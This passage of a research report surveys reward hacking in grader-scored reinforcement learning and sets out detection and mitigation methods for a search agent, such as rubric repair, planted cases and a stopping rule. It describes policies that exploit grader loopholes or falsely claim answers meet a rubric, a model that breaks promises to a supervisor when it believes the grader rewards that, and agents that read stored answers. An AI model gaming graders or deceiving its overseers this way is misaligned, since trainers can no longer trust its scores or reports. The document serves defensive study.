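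Exposure predicts only the first loophole. In several runs, another pattern appeared later that the grader accepted more often, and in some of these runs it replaced the first. A team that measures exposure only once, before training, could therefore miss a more damaging problem later.

#### Hard prompts

Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. It had solved the easy ones five to seven times. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, which could explain some of the difference, but there are also two reasons to expect difficulty to matter with GRPO.

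A reward gives an answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded. A worthless answer that receives the only reward in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.58 for each rewarded answer when six of the eight are rewarded.

Second, a pattern has to do better than the average attempt for training to reinforce it. On easy problems, the vulnerable graders accepted 61% to 67% of all attempts early in training. A pattern that they accept 60% of the time would do slightly worse than average, so training would discourage it. On hard problems they accepted only 19% to 23% of attempts, so the same pattern would do much better than average.

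A search agent would be in the same position when good pages are hard to find, because an overrated echo page could receive the only reward in its group.

For exposure to apply to documents, "produces" would have to mean that the policy's queries return a certain kind of page. Pages that repeat the question are probably far more common than pages with text meant to influence graders. A policy could therefore exploit the pages that repeat the question first, even if the grader wrongly rewards the other kind more often. These pages would also turn up without anyone planting them, so the low natural rates in the mathematics experiment may be little reason to expect low rates in search.

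The two studies of when hacking begins also cover different kinds of loophole. Lyu and colleagues ignored any response with real mathematical work, so the hacking patterns they studied replace a proper answer. The features in Wang and colleagues' experiment can appear in an otherwise good answer and spread along with it. Document grading probably has both kinds of loophole. An echo page replaces a useful one, while official-looking language can appear on any page, useful or not.

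### Rubrics that separate good from excellent

Some of the evidence favours rubrics. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that well-made rubrics reduce over-optimisation, in which further training raises the reward but lowers quality. It argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors at the top of the scale, where the reward has to separate excellent answers from good ones.

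A grader that always recognises a 0 or a 1 but can't tell a 2 from a 3 gives a useful reward early in training, when most attempts deserve a 0 or a 1. Later, when every attempt deserves a 2 or a 3, any difference between their grades comes from chance or bias, but GRPO still reinforces the attempts with higher grades.

The proposed remedy is to compare strong answers and write criteria that describe what makes one better than another. For the rice question, someone could compare a page that says leftovers keep for "a few days" with the storage guide, which says "three to four days". This comparison suggests adding the criterion "gives the storage time as a number of days".

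This is compatible with the results in medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues used existing rubrics that mostly gave credit for including content. The two papers share three authors. Better criteria at the top of the scale should help with gaps in a rubric, but they can't stop a weak grader from misapplying it.

Rubrics written by comparing strong answers may also miss faults that training creates. If both answers are of normal length, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion against answers nearly three times as long. If none of the pages compared is a sprawling article, the rubric may not penalise one. I therefore expect these rubrics to delay over-optimisation rather than prevent it, unless someone updates them with examples from the policy being trained.

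### Learning to please graders in general

The policies in these experiments found loopholes by trial and error. A more capable model might learn a general habit of working out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

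They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, they said the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

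| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do this. More importantly, its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Later versions also sided with the grader more, on average, in 14 coding tests where the disagreement was about harmless style choices.

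The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

One possible reason for such differences is how varied the training is. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking what the grader rewards earns high scores on many different tasks. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and this could help test the idea on real models.

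None of this work tested document graders. If the habit carries over to them, a search agent wouldn't have to discover by chance that its grader gives higher scores to official-looking pages. Its earlier training could lead it to put "official advice" in its first query, so it would encounter that loophole often from the start. A small query writer trained on a single task is less likely to develop the habit than a general-purpose model already trained on many graded tasks.

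## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

A team can fix the grader and the rubric before training, make the reward harder to exploit during training, and regularly compare the reward with evidence that the policy never trains on. As with the training experiments, nearly all published tests of these methods used policies that write answers.

### Before training

#### Bad pages that the grader accepts

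The easiest test is to collect several kinds of bad pages and count how often the grader gives each kind a 2 or a 3. The kinds should include echo pages, pages on a neighbouring subject, long rambling articles and pages with text meant to influence graders. Multiplying each rate by how often the policy's queries return that kind of page gives a rough version of exposure, the measure that predicted the first loophole in the mathematics experiment.

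Overall agreement with people is a poor measure here because it doesn't show whether a grader's errors are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with their reference panel, about four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's errors on the science criteria were wrong acceptances. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B disagreed with the panel on only 9% of those criteria, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini, so a grader doesn't have to be large to be much safer.

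Fifty pages of each kind is a reasonable start. If the grader accepts none of the 50, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%. A policy that makes thousands of attempts can find a loophole that works that often. The test also misses any kind of bad page that nobody thought to include.

The code that reads the grades needs testing too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model scored software from 1 to 5 and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to make its scores match reference scores more closely. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader's output then contained no readable scores, and the code that read it silently filled in a 3 every time. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the empty rubric. Testing that code on a few broken outputs before training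 would expose a default like this.

#### Questions with no acceptable answer

Rubrics written by a language model can reward a confident answer where none is possible. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 tasks to test for this. Each task has a few documents and a question that pushes for a conclusion the documents don't support. The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
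2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one under the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against a list of claims that the documents don't support.

The rubric fails if the attacker's answer breaks the rules on that list and scores at least as high as the honest answer. One task required the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents included no prevention trials. One of the rubric's criteria gave full marks for answering "0.0%". The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

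On 150 of the tasks, the attacker beat between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. On 45 especially hard tasks, it beat 36% to 98%. On those same 45 tasks, the attacker never beat rubrics written to follow the list of unsupported claims. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence helped somewhat, but the attacker still beat 22% to 49% of their rubrics on the hard tasks.

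The failure rates depend heavily on the model that does the final check. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, changing that model raised the failure rate on the hard tasks from 33% to 76%. The main results used the model that gave the lowest figure, so they may understate the failure rates. Rubrics also vary from one draft to the next. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that didn't. A team should therefore test the rubric it will use, not just the model that wrote it.

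For a search agent, an impossible task is a question that no page in the collection answers. A model can pick out the pages most likely to score well, and any page that gets a 2 or a 3 reveals a fault in the rubric or the grader. The test also needs some answerable questions, because otherwise a rubric that gave every page a 0 would pass. *ImpossibleRubrics* includes 48 answerable tasks for this reason.

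#### Attacking and repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to improve a rubric. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. This process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds pass without a change.

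Suppose a rubric has the criterion "states how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge". A page that wrongly says "three to four weeks" meets it. A model could repair the criterion to read "states that cooked rice keeps for three to four days". The main risk is that the model writing the repair has the wrong storage time, in which case the rubric will reward wrong pages from then on.

The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score in 77.1% of cases, averaged over nine test sets. The figure was 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*. Describing possible faults without writing an answer gave only 71.7%. The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria, and the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

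Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which suggests they weren't just writing longer answers. But the study didn't measure reward hacking directly. The method needs several model calls per round, which takes little compute for one general rubric but a lot for thousands of separate ones. For a search agent, the attacker should search the collection for faulty pages instead of writing them, because those are the pages a policy can find.

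### During training

#### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can learn a trick for one criterion because that criterion earns the same reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the reward less predictable by ignoring a random part of the rubric:

reward = weight of the met criteria that remain / weight of all the criteria that remain

All the attempts at a question get the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The selection of criteria changes at the next step. The grader still marks every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

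The researchers trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. These are the stronger judge's scores for the policy with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
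|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it hidden. In medicine, the only subject where the researchers tried hiding 60% of the criteria, doing so was slightly worse than hiding none. Peak scores were similar with and without hidden criteria, so stopping the full-rubric run near its peak would have worked better than continuing to train with criteria hidden.

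Dropout is less effective when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout, which hides similar criteria as a group, gave better results in both subjects.

The method suits long rubrics. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, which came from the same collection, had about 26 criteria per question. The weighted rubric for the rice question has four, and the software always keeps at least three, so it could hide only one. If it hid the +5 criterion for stating the storage time, a page with storage tips and a source but no storage time would score 3/3 instead of 3/8. The essential criteria and penalties in a short document rubric should therefore never be hidden, which may leave too little to hide. The method can't be used with a single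 grade from 0 to 3, because there are no criteria to hide.

#### Requiring a quotation

The quotation check suggested earlier for misleading comments can also stop a grader from rewarding an answer that only claims to contain the required content. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a policy first imitated answers from a larger model that was given the rubric, then trained on rubric scores for science questions. It learned to assert that its answers were complete. When asked for a physics derivation, it said that the derivation was there and that the answer met the rubric's criteria, and the grader gave it full marks.

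After 600 steps of training on rubric scores, a search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers. The researchers regraded these with the same model, but told it to give no credit for claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion. A program then removed credit if the quotation was missing from the answer or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Stage | Average score |
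|---|---|
| Original grades | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Regrading accounts for about 96% of the fall and the program's checks for the other 4%. The new prompt both refused credit for claims and asked for quotations, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more. Another policy, which was first trained on the larger model's word probabilities instead of its finished answers, barely lost any score. This is weak evidence about whether the stricter prompt is fair to good answers, because the phrase search had flagged only 1.7% of that policy's answers for regrading.

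The researchers applied the stricter prompt only after training. A policy trained against it might learn to write sentences that make good quotations. A search policy can't write the pages it retrieves, but it can look for pages that contain such sentences.

Requiring a quotation should expose echo pages but not the raw-rice page, because that page does contain the sentence "Uncooked brown rice keeps for up to a year in the fridge". One remedy is to make a second call to the model, giving it only the question and the quotation, and ask whether the quotation answers the question. This doubles the number of calls unless the software checks only pages that got a 2 or a 3.

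#### Updating the grader with the policy

A grader tested before training can become unreliable as the policy finds new kinds of page. One response is to update the grader or its rubric during training, using examples from the current policy. Qin and colleagues cite EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO as systems that take similar approaches. The closest evidence from a search agent comes from *Search-G1*, in which the estimate of whether the policy relied on its documents became little better than guessing until the software refitted it.

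Updating the grader takes extra computing and makes rewards harder to compare across versions. If a new version stops giving 3s to echo pages, the average reward might fall from 2.1 to 1.7 although the policy hasn't changed. The team has to regrade a fixed set of pages after each update to measure the shift, and the same version must grade all attempts at a question. If the updates use no new human labels, the grader and the policy can drift together away from what people want. The graders used for detection should stay fixed.

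### Detecting reward hacking

#### A reference panel

A reference panel like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used can regrade a sample of the policy's results at regular intervals. Yang and colleagues look at whether the reference and training scores move in the same direction. A constant difference in leniency could explain a gap between the scores, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of hacking, but it couldn't make the panel's scores fall while the training grader's rise. In Yang and colleagues' medical run with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 while the training grader's kept rising to 72%.

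This test can still fail if the panel's errors change as the policy changes. A panel that uses the training rubric will also miss whatever the rubric omits, so some of its checks should use no rubric. The stronger judge in the dropout study cost about 20 times as much per token as the training grader, so it is affordable only for a sample.

#### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt:

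1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Calculate the same figure for the same answer with only the question in the prompt.
4. Subtract the second step's result from the third's, and average over all the answers.

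If an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is on average about 74% as likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could read the rubric.

Across the four main training runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, both the gap and the panel's score stopped improving partway through training, while the reward kept rising. This turning point is better evidence that the gap tracks the panel's score than the correlations are, because any two measures that mostly rise during training will be strongly correlated.

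The gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in every run, which is a wide margin given that the medical runs lasted about 450 steps. A team could use the gap to decide when to call in the panel, but not to choose exactly when to stop. They also couldn't use it to detect faults the rubric doesn't cover.

Nobody has tested the measure on search agents. The policy would write queries instead of answers, and a rubric that describes good pages might hardly change their wording. If the gap is close to zero before training, the measure would reveal little.

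#### An agent that reads training logs

A language model can search training logs for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent for this and tested it on the six runs in which their policy had exploited a bias they had added to the grader. The agent saw the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and measured how common that feature was at the training steps in between to find when it began to increase sharply.

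| Detector | Runs missed | Total error in dating the start | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent | 0 of 6 | 120 steps | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with the same model | 0 of 6 | 198 steps | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 of 6 | 274 steps | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor, three answers at each of 16 steps | 3 of 6 | 217 steps in the other three | $0.003 |

The agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the total error came from the fixed-layout run, where hacking developed so gradually that its starting point is debatable.

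These results show that the agent can identify when hacking occurred once a run is over, but not that it can detect hacking early enough to intervene. Every run in the test contained hacking, so the test did not measure a false-alarm rate, although the researchers had two runs without hacking that they could have used to estimate one. Each run also had only one added bias. The agent sometimes mislabelled the feature, for example by describing the warm closing phrases as padding. A person should therefore read the answers it cites before changing the grader.

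For a search agent, the logs should include the queries, the pages and the grades. A simple count of phrases in high-scoring queries might reveal the spread of "complete guide" just as well as the log-reading agent would. The agent would be more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to count.

#### Planted cases

A planted case is a test that a system can pass only by cheating. In Wahi's work on agents that review contracts, one test case had a nonsensical reference answer by mistake, and agents that passed it turned out to have read the stored answers. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

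One test question for the search agent could have a deliberately false reference answer, such as "cooked rice keeps for exactly 61 hours". An agent that gives this answer has probably seen the reference. Other planted questions could ask about invented foods, which no page in the collection covers. A score of 3 on one of these questions shows that the grader has accepted a page that can't answer it.

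Planted cases take little effort to write, but they have to stay out of training, or the policy may earn rewards for passing them. They are better at catching leaked answers and blatant grading errors than a slight preference for long pages. A single 3 may be a random error. If the grader gives a 3 to 2% of useless pages, a check with 20 planted questions will produce at least one 3 about a third of the time, but three or more less than 1% of the time.

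#### Labels that nobody tunes on

Human labels stop being an independent check once a team uses them to improve the grader. After Wahi tuned the software grader on 15 items, it matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, which includes those 15, agreement was 51.9%. These figures imply that the grader matched on 12 of the tuning items and on 16 (41%) of the other 39.

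Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers scored the 15 items, but a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39, so the second figure doesn't purely measure agreement with people. Either way, a team needs one set of labels for improving the grader and another only for testing it.

### A monitoring plan for the rice question

Suppose a team trains a search agent for 500 steps on questions about storing food, including the one about cooked rice. The grader scores each page from 0 to 3 against the user's original question, and that score is the reward. The team sets aside 200 similar questions for testing. The numbers and thresholds below are illustrative.

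**Automatic checks.** Every 25 steps, the current policy searches for all 200 test questions. The training grader and a panel of three other models grade the first page it finds for each question. The training grader also regrades the pages from step 0, to check whether its severity has shifted. Over 21 checks, the panel makes 12,600 calls, which cost about $2,500 at 20 cents each. The training grades cost about $46,000 at the earlier rate of 9,216 one-cent calls per step.

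**Human labels.** People label all 200 pages from step 0. Every 100 steps after that, they label 130 more without seeing any model's grade:

- 100 pages chosen at random, which the team uses only to estimate the policy's true progress
- 30 pages that the training grader scored much higher than the panel did, which the team can use to find loopholes and repair the grader.

This comes to 850 labels, or about seven hours at half a minute each.

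The team plots the average grades from the training grader, the panel and the human assessors on one chart. A second chart shows the average length of queries and pages, and the share of queries that copy the user's question or contain phrases such as "complete guide". In TikTok's pilot, length gave the early warning of reward hacking. A third chart shows how many of 20 planted questions about invented foods received a grade of 3.

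**The stopping rule.** Training pauses when both of these conditions hold:

- The gap between the training grader and the panel is at least 0.3 of a grade wider than at step 0.
- The panel's average has not reached a new high for three checks in a row.

Requiring two signals reduces false alarms. Here is how the rule might work:

| Step | Training grader | Panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
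| 200 | 1.85 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 225 | 1.92 | 1.59 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 1.99 | 1.57 | 0.42 |
| 275 | 2.06 | 1.54 | 0.52 |

At step 275, the gap is 0.32 wider than at the start and the panel's best result came three checks earlier, so training pauses. People then label the pages from both step 200 and step 275 for all 200 test questions, in mixed order. Suppose the average label falls from 1.55 to 1.48. If the change per question has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.14. The fall of 0.07 could be chance, but it rules out the gain of 0.21 in the training grader's scores. The team returns to the policy from step 200.

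Other patterns call for different responses:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The grader and the panel rise, but human grades stay flat or fall over two rounds | Errors that the models share, or a gap in the rubric | Stop, and ask the assessors what is wrong with the pages |
| All three rise, but "complete guide" spreads through the queries | A harmless habit or an early loophole | Continue, and have people label 30 of those pages |
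| Three or more planted questions earn a 3 | The grader accepts useless pages | Pause and read the pages |
| The grader's scores for the step 0 pages change | A model update | Pause, and regrade the earlier pages before comparing averages |

Before restarting from step 200, the team adds the pages that the grader scored too high to its collection of bad pages, repairs the rubric or replaces the grader, and runs the acceptance test again. If the new grader still gives many of those pages a 3, further training will probably lead the policy back to them.
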